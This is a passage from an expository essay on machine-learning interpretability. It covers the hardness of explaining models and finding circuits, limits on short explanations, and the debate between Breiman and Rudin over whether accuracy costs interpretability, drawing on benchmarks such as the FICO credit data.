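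Linear models are harder to explain as a whole because a variable with a small weight may matter only in rare combinations. Suppose a model approves applicants if 30*a* + 50*b* + 70*c* + *d* is at least 81, and each variable is 0 or 1. Then *d* matters only if the other terms add up to exactly 80, which happens when *a* and *b* are 1 and *c* is 0. If the threshold were 91, *d* would never matter, because no combination of the other terms adds up to 90. With 60 variables, there could be more than 10¹⁷ combinations to check.

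However, a list of the variables that matter explains little about a model. For the bank's tree, the list is job, savings and guarantor, which does not show how they combine. Linear models and deep networks also fall into the same category for this question, although people find small linear models far easier to understand. The time a computer needs to answer a question is therefore not a reliable measure of how well people understand the model.

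The computation needed to explain a single output also depends on the kind of explanation. A ReLU network applies the same linear formula to every input in a region where the same units are switched on. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) explains an output by describing the boundaries of the region that its input falls in. For a network with *n* units, finding the boundaries that matter requires solving *n* linear programs, which are optimisation problems that computers solve efficiently.

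Explaining why the network did *not* give some other output can require a search through all the regions, of which there may be 2ⁿ. For the network with 231 parameters and 20 hidden units described earlier, the first explanation requires solving 20 linear programs, while the second can require searching up to 1,048,576 regions. The first takes little computation because it covers only one region, whereas a sufficient reason has to hold for all values of the inputs it leaves out.

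### Searching for circuits

These questions all concern a model's inputs and outputs. Adolfi and colleagues asked similar questions about circuits inside a network. They defined a *sufficient circuit* as a set of units that still produces the network's output when all other units are switched off.

Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete if the circuit has to work for one input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to work for every input. Finding a small set of units whose ablation changes the output for one input is also NP-complete. Limiting the network's depth does not remove the difficulty. Accepting a circuit slightly larger than the smallest does not remove it either, because under standard assumptions no efficient method can guarantee to get close to the smallest size in every case.

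Some tasks are easier. Given two sets of inputs, it is fast to find the units that are strongly active on every input in one set and only weakly active on every input in the other. It is also fast to find a sufficient circuit for one input, along with one unit that the circuit cannot lose:

1. Put the units in any order and imagine removing them one by one. The whole network gives the right output. If the empty network does not, some removal must cause the change.
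2. Remove half the units and test the output.
3. If the output is still right, restore half of the removed units' complement by removing half of those that remain. If it is wrong, put back half of the units just removed.
4. Keep halving the range until only one unit separates a working circuit from a broken one.

Each test halves the part of the order where the break could be, so searching a million units takes only about 20 tests. But the rest of the circuit may contain any number of useless units. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automatic methods, which remove one component at a time, succeed because they find this less demanding kind of circuit. That could also explain why the methods often disagree.

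*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows how a circuit can seem minimal when it is not. In a simplified version of its example, one part outputs *y* and two others both output *x*, where *x* and *y* are 0 or 1. The final output is 1 if an odd number of parts output 1. The two copies of *x* always cancel, so the part that outputs *y* is enough by itself. But removing any single part changes the output for some inputs, so someone who tested the parts one at a time would conclude that all three were necessary. Testing the units of the doubling network one at a time leads to the opposite mistake, because no unit seems to matter.

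### How short can an explanation be?

If every accurate explanation of a model were too long to read, a faster computer would not help. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function *g* that imitates the model *f*, and measures both by their description length, *K*. Its central theorem is that if *K*(*g*) is significantly less than *K*(*f*), then *g* must differ from *f* for at least one input.

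The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose *g* gives the same output as *f* for every input. Then they are the same function.
2. The shortest program for *g* therefore also computes *f*.
3. So *K*(*f*) cannot be greater than *K*(*g*), which contradicts the assumption that *g* is simpler.

The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition of description length, because no program shorter than the shortest one can compute the same function. The argument would also apply to a tax table or a railway timetable.

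The theorem also doesn't imply that a model with many parameters needs a long explanation. "Multiply by two" completely explains the million-parameter doubling network. Nobody knows the description length of most real networks, so the theorem cannot show that a particular one has no short explanation.

The unavoidable error may be tiny. If a trained network multiplies its input by 2.0003, the explanation "it doubles its input" is wrong for every input except zero, but only by 0.015%. The error may also be rare. Suppose a model with 20 yes-or-no inputs follows a short rule except in 100 arbitrary cases. Listing the exceptions could take up to 2,000 bits, at 20 bits each. Leaving them out gives a much shorter explanation that is still right for more than 99.99% of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. That may be accurate enough for a film recommender, but not for a medical device if the exceptions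 include dangerous doses.

Rao also claims that any explanation with a shorter description than the model must have some average error. This is false if the exceptions never occur in practice. In the same example, if all 100 exceptions are impossible combinations, such as a patient who is both under 10 and over 60, the short rule has no average error.

### Random functions and smooth ones

Short explanations fail for random functions. Suppose somebody tosses a coin to choose the output for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of *n* yes-or-no inputs. There are far fewer short programs than possible functions, so it is very unlikely that any short program matches most of the outputs. Rao concludes that explanations of almost any length below 2ⁿ bits will be wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs.

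That limit is too high. An explanation could store the correct outputs for 60% of the inputs and give the more common output among the rest for all the others. It would be wrong for at most 20% of all inputs, and for large *n* it would need only slightly more than 0.6 × 2ⁿ bits. Rao's proof works only up to about 0.18 × 2ⁿ bits. Even an explanation of that length is far too long for a person to read if *n* is large. But a network that predicts new cases well has found some regularity, so it is not computing a random function.

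For functions that change smoothly, Rao divides the possible inputs into small cells and records one output for each. With ten divisions per variable, two variables require 100 cells and 20 variables require 10²⁰. However, some smooth functions have much shorter descriptions. For example, one line exactly describes the average of 20 variables. Real data may also occupy only a small part of the input space. If 1,000 variables effectively vary in only ten independent ways, the number of cells depends on those ten, not the full 1,000.

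Explanations can be much shorter if they cover only similar cases. Suppose a model's estimate of a house price changes by at most £3,000 per square metre, and its estimate for one house is £200,000. "About £200,000" is then within £6,000 of the model's estimate for any otherwise identical house whose area differs by up to two square metres. Rao claims that explanations also stay very short for larger regions, but the proof leaves out the space needed to store a different value for each part of the region.

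Rao applies the results to regulation and argues that no law can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error all at once. This follows if "negligible" means no error for any input and the models have very long descriptions, but not if a regulator accepts rare errors or asks only for an accurate explanation of each decision. The price of explainability for clustering is more useful because it measures how much worse a clustering can get when it must have a particular kind of simple description.

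### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorems about computing explanations also leave open how hard typical models are to explain. A problem can be NP-hard even if most cases are easy. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis focuses on the worst case, and they do not present it as the definitive measure of interpretability. Adolfi and colleagues think trained networks could have structure that makes circuits easier to find, but that the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

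Hadad and colleagues compared two ways of finding circuits in small image networks. The ordinary method, which checks a circuit on sample images, took less than a second on average. Depending on the data, only 9.5% to 46.5% of its circuits still matched the network under all small changes to those images. When the researchers used a verifier to prove the match, all of the circuits passed and were only slightly larger, but finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes on average.

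One of their other methods includes an NP-complete step, which modern software can often solve quickly. The larger obstacle is that verifiers do not yet work on the most advanced models. Researchers can use faster methods on those models if they give up the guarantees. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the model. This is consistent with the hardness results, which apply to methods that must always find a small enough circuit if one exists.

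Explaining a decision can be harder in the worst case when the reason only has to hold usually, rather than always. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites proofs of this for several types of model, including neural networks. Calculating exactly how often a reason holds requires counting the completions that keep the same output, but estimating this for one proposed reason is easy. If the decision stays the same in 900 of 1,000 random completions, the true share is probably between 88% and 92%. Finding the smallest reason that usually holds can still be hard, because there are so many possible reasons to check.

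A sufficient reason always exists for a single output, because the complete input guarantees that output, but it may be too long to help. If the smallest sufficient reason for a diagnosis contains 5,000 pixels, a doctor learns little from it, even if a computer found it quickly.

A whole model can have a shorter explanation than one of its decisions seems to need. Under the rule that requires 10 of 20 conditions, someone who meets all 20 has 184,756 equally short reasons for being approved, since any 10 are enough, but one sentence describes the rule completely. Overcoming inference-opacity requires a general description like that sentence. None of these theorems shows whether a typical large network has a general description that is short enough to understand and accurate enough to use.

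## Must accuracy be paid for in interpretability?

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued that models people can read rarely predict as well as more complex ones. If they did, nobody would need to explain a large network. "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," he wrote, and he called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the *Occam dilemma*. He had worked on both sides of it, helping to develop CART, a method for building decision trees, and later inventing random forests. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction.

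The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed this view in 2019 and restated her case in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). She argues that simple models predict about as well as complex ones for most problems that combine *tabular data* with partly random outcomes, such as whether a borrower will default. Tabular data has a row for each case and a column for each input variable.

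### Curves instead of straight lines

Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict partly because the only simple models he considered were linear models and CART trees. CART chooses one question at a time and never checks whether a different first question would have led to a better tree. Newer programs search for the best small tree as a whole, which was not feasible on the computers of 1984.

A *generalised additive model*, or GAM, is a more flexible relative of the linear model. It gives each input variable a curve instead of a fixed weight:

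score = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ)

If every curve is a straight line, this is a linear model. For a yes-or-no outcome, a further step converts the score into a probability, so that a score of 0 means 50% and −2 means about 12%.

The risk that a convicted person will reoffend falls with age and then levels off. Suppose a risk score should fall by 2 points between ages 20 and 40 and then stay the same. A linear model can't fit this pattern, because it has to subtract the same amount for every year. If it subtracts 0.1, the score is right at 40 but 2 points too low at 60, and if it subtracts 0.05, the score is right at 60 but 1 point too high at 40. A generalized additive model (GAM) can follow the curve, and people can still read it as one chart per variable, because the effect of each variable doesn't depend on the others.

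### Many models with nearly the same error

Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at Fair Isaac, disagreed with Breiman in a published comment on the 2001 article. He had found that models with 27 to 36 input variables performed equally well on test data. He then tried adding interactions, but nothing improved on his original scorecard, which also slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm.

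Newer data from the same company, now called FICO, gives a similar picture. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, report these results for predicting who will default on a loan:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Support vector machine, straight boundary | 72.0% |
| Neural network with 8 layers | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
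| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 72.7% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% |
| Decision tree with 7 end points | about 72% |
| GAM with 11 input variables | 72.4% |

The results for most of these models varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so few of the differences mean much.

Breiman named this the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The *Rashomon set* contains every model *f* in a class that satisfies

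error(*f*) ≤ lowest error in the class + *θ*

where the analyst chooses the tolerance *θ*. The definition normally uses errors on the training data. If we use the test results above instead, and set *θ* to two percentage points, the set includes every model in the table except the random forest.

These models reach similar accuracy in different ways. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled the data on how much of their available credit people were using, the logistic regression's loss rose by 23%, but the additive risk model's did not change. A reader of the additive model can therefore learn why it rejects an applicant, but cannot conclude that credit use is unrelated to default.

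### How noise makes models hard to tell apart

Rudin's argument for expecting simple and accurate models has three steps:

1. Randomness in the outcomes, or *noise*, makes many different models nearly equal in error.
2. A large Rashomon set tends to contain some simple models.
3. A simple and accurate model therefore probably exists.

She learned about noise from a project that began in 2007, in which her team predicted fires and explosions in New York's manholes. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and records of underground equipment dating back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. But engineers could comment on the logistic regression, and their comments helped the team correct the data and redefine the problem, which made the predictions more accurate.

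Some arithmetic shows why noise has this effect. If a model's error rate is *e*, and chance then reverses a share *ρ* of the outcomes, the error rate becomes

*e* + *ρ*(1 − 2*e*)

Suppose one model is wrong 10% of the time and another 20%. If chance reverses 35% of the outcomes, their error rates become 38% and 41%, and the gap between them shrinks from ten percentage points to three. This noise also makes the measured error rates less precise. With 500 test cases, the first model's measured error typically varies by about 1.3 points without noise and 2.2 points with it, so the two models become hard to tell apart.

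*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how noise leads analysts to simpler models. A flexible model fits accidental patterns in noisy training data and does worse on new cases. The analyst notices this in testing and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees. When the researchers added noise to four real data sets, the best tree depth fell. In 19 data sets, they also found that simpler classes have a higher *Rashomon ratio*, the share of a class's models that belong to its Rashomon set.

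Suppose 10,000 out of a million large trees are in their Rashomon set (a ratio of 1%), and 50 out of 1,000 small trees are in theirs (5%). Good models are easier to find among the small trees, but each set is defined relative to the best tree of its own size. The higher ratio therefore doesn't mean that the best small tree is as accurate as the best large one, which has to be tested.

Noise favours simple models most when data is limited. With 50,000 test cases instead of 500, measured error would vary by only about 0.2 points, and the three-point gap would be obvious. A flexible model with more training data is also less likely to mistake chance patterns for real ones.

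### When does a large set contain a simple model?

For the second step, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, proved a theorem with two main conditions:

- *Smoothness*: if two models are a distance *δ* apart, their losses differ by at most *K* × *δ*, where *K* is a constant.
- *Approximation*: every model in the complex class's Rashomon set has a simple model within distance *δ*.

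Suppose the Rashomon set contains 40 complex models that are all more than 2*δ* from one another. No simple model can be within *δ* of two of them, so each has a different simple neighbour, and there are at least 40 accurate simple models. If *K* is 1 and *δ* is 0.01, each simple model's loss is at most 0.01 higher than its complex neighbour's. A larger Rashomon set can contain more models that far apart, so it guarantees more accurate simple models.

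The approximation condition applies to the best complex model too, so a simple model with nearly the same loss must exist even if the Rashomon set is tiny. The size of the set affects only how many such simple models there are.

Size matters more if simple models are scattered among the complex ones but not close to all of them. If 1% of 100,000 models are good, a simple class of 526 models drawn at random from them has about a 99.5% chance of including at least one good model. But as the researchers acknowledge, nobody chooses a simple class at random. All the linear models, for example, could be far from the good models.

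The block-sorting rule described earlier shows how the approximation condition can fail. It outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. A GAM adds one number for colour and another for shape, so the scores of a red cylinder and a blue box have the same total as those of a red box and a blue cylinder. To reproduce the rule, the GAM would have to score both blocks in the first pair above a cut-off and both in the second pair below it, which is impossible because the totals are equal. A two-level tree can represent the rule exactly. An analyst who tried only GAMs could wrongly conclude that the problem required a complex model.

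Semenova and colleagues accept that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice. They suggest training several standard types of model as an indirect test. If all of them do about equally well on new data, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

### Comparisons on tabular data

Benchmarks give Rudin a good deal of support. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven types of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 data sets in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024). After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" for tabular data. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), boosted trees and the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM that builds its curves from many small trees, had the best average results across ten data sets.

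The largest comparison, *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), collected results for 430 data sets from 143 papers. It found no significant difference on average between generalised additive models (GAMs) and neural networks on any of three common measures. But networks tended to do better on larger data sets and with more input variables, although this advantage narrowed over time. The link with data set size is what we would expect if noise favours simple models mainly when data is scarce.

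Most of the networks in those papers were basic. *TabArena* (2025) tested 16 models on 51 data sets and found that newer networks, and foundation models for small data sets, matched or beat boosted trees. Combining several models' predictions greatly improved the results. If GAMs only match boosted trees, they may be less accurate than the best current systems.

Small differences in accuracy can also matter more than they seem to. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often have over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Suppose this means 90% of the improvement over guessing. If guesses are wrong half the time and a complex model is wrong 10% of the time, the simple model is wrong 14% of the time, which means it makes 40% more mistakes than the complex one.

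*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods with each other on 216 data sets. On the 137 with numerical outcomes, EBMs did best, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Linear models were near the bottom, so restricting models to straight lines reduced accuracy. On the 79 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, most methods performed too similarly to rank.

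Two of their results count against Rudin's position. Optimised trees were much smaller than ordinary ones but no more accurate, which casts doubt on her explanation for the B that Breiman gave trees. This result is not conclusive, because the researchers limited ordinary trees to six levels and training to five minutes. Symbolic regression also fell behind other methods as data sets grew, apparently because its bias towards short formulas kept it from capturing finer patterns. But the study included no opaque models, so it cannot show how much accuracy people lose by avoiding them.

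### Accuracy in a new setting

Most benchmarks test a model on cases from the same source as its training data. But a hospital may use a model trained on another hospital's patients, and a simpler model can then be more accurate. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, proved this for a case in which both hospitals share a linear pattern but have different nonlinear ones.

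In the simplest version, the nonlinear pattern is *A* times as strong in the new hospital as in the old one. A linear model leaves it out, which adds *A*² to the squared error, in units of the original pattern's size. A flexible model applies the old pattern at full strength, which adds (1 − *A*)². The linear model is therefore better when *A* is less than ½:

| *A* | Added error, linear model | Added error, flexible model |
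|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

This assumes that both models have learned the old hospital's patterns perfectly and that the mix of patients is the same. Lin and colleagues stress that a linear model has no such advantage if the linear pattern itself changes.

It is unclear how often the linear model does better in practice. Billa and colleagues also tested methods on data whose outcomes fell in a different range from those in the training data. Linear models with a penalty on large weights held up relatively well, but EBMs and symbolic regression still did best on numerical outcomes.

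### The cost of finding a simple model

A simple, accurate model may exist but take a lot of computation to find. Finding the best sparse model of several kinds, including decision trees, can be NP-hard, and for some kinds no efficient method can guarantee even a close approximation. For the FICO data, though, one program found the tree with seven end points in 8.1 seconds and another found the GAM in about three seconds. In tests by Billa and colleagues, optimised trees took roughly 100 times as long to train as ordinary ones.

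Interpretable models may demand more in human effort than in computation. Rudin and colleagues say that they are not easier to design, partly because users can see the flaws and ask for changes. Each request can mean setting up and solving a new problem. An opaque model draws fewer such requests, but only because its flaws are harder to see. To reduce the repeated work, Rudin and colleagues propose computing the whole Rashomon set of a simple class of models in advance and letting users choose from it. For one data set on reoffending, a program produced the 1,365 best small decision trees for users to browse.

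### Images and language

Rudin accepts that large neural networks dominate image and language tasks, and attributes this to the lack of noise in those tasks. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, but of two borrowers with identical records, one may repay and the other default. When there is little noise, fewer models have nearly the same error, so her argument gives less reason to expect that one of them is simple.

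However, noise cannot be the whole explanation. Language models learn by predicting the next word, which is very noisy because many different words could follow a phrase like "The weather was". Large networks still predict it far better than simple models do. The enormous amount of training text helps them separate real patterns from chance. The approximation condition probably fails too, because no known class of simple models comes close to the best language models.

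Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, object similarly to Rudin's suggestion that researchers can often improve a simple model by designing better input variables for it. Crook and colleagues reply that researchers tried this for decades with images and language, and that networks which learned their own features then did much better. People can recognise a chair at a glance but cannot describe what it looks like in terms of pixels.

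This record is good evidence that nobody knows how to build a readable model that can do these tasks, though it does not prove that such a model is impossible. Language models with named concepts, such as Steerling-8B, make only the last step of the calculation readable.

Crook and colleagues also think Rudin is too pessimistic about post-hoc explanations. They cite a test of methods meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's output. Some, including Grad-CAM, passed, but Guided Backpropagation failed. Passing rules out only one way an explanation can be unfaithful to the network. As these explanations become more faithful, people give up less by choosing an opaque model.

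### Does expressivity always cost interpretability?

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) argue in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* that a trade-off is unavoidable for a more basic reason. They call one model more *expressive* than another if it can approximate every function the other can, and some that the other can't. GAMs are more expressive than linear models, and large networks are more expressive than GAMs. Restricting a model to forms that people can read therefore excludes some functions, a loss they describe as fundamental. For a task like language, where the right function is unknown and very complicated, they recommend expressive models such as transformers.

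The loss of expressivity reduces accuracy only if the task needs one of the excluded functions. Gambhir and colleagues allow for this by recommending the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough for the task. Rudin could accept that advice. She and Breiman disagree about how much expressivity a typical tabular dataset requires.

The answer also depends on which models count as interpretable:

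- Breiman seems to have meant linear models and CART trees. He wrote that doctors could not interpret "a black box containing fifty trees hooked together".
- Rudin includes any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as an optimised tree or a GAM.
- Gambhir and colleagues consider ensembles of decision trees somewhat interpretable, although they stress that such rankings are subjective.
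- Billa and colleagues include *k*-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar past cases and has to store all of them.

The medical students mentioned earlier also rated a random forest almost as highly as a single tree. On the data sets with numerical outcomes, choosing an interpretable model means giving up a lot of accuracy if only linear models count as interpretable, but less if EBMs count too. EBMs can also include interactions between variables, which makes them more accurate on some data but harder to read.

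### A genuine trade-off or a lack of technique?

The philosophers Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, set two conditions for a genuine trade-off. It must be impossible to have both fully at once, and the choice must be hard, with each option better than the other in some relevant way. In the FICO data, readable models were as accurate as the others, so the first condition is not met.

The question has been compared to a dispute about fairness. Researchers had shown that a model generally cannot satisfy both of two statistical definitions of fairness. The philosopher Fabian Beigang then argued that techniques from causal inference could modify the definitions so that they no longer conflict. Better techniques might likewise remove some conflicts between accuracy and interpretability, as optimised scorecards and GAMs already have for some tabular data. Crook and colleagues are more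 cautious, arguing that the trade-off depends on the resources available, the type of task and the risks involved.

Grote and Buchholz argue that people can resolve the conflict between accuracy and interpretability without moral judgements once they specify where and why they will use a model. Either some model is both, or one option is clearly better for that purpose. For example, a scientist who wants to know which variables affect a disease gains little from a slightly more accurate model that nobody can interpret. An opaque model has few drawbacks for someone sorting holiday photographs.

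Medical diagnosis is a harder case. Suppose an opaque model misses five tumours in every 1,000 scans and a readable one misses eight, but doctors can spot some of the readable model's mistakes. If the hospital wants to find as many tumours as possible, it can test which model helps its doctors find more. But patients may also want reasons for their diagnosis, and no accuracy test can determine how many more missed tumours would be acceptable in exchange for those reasons.
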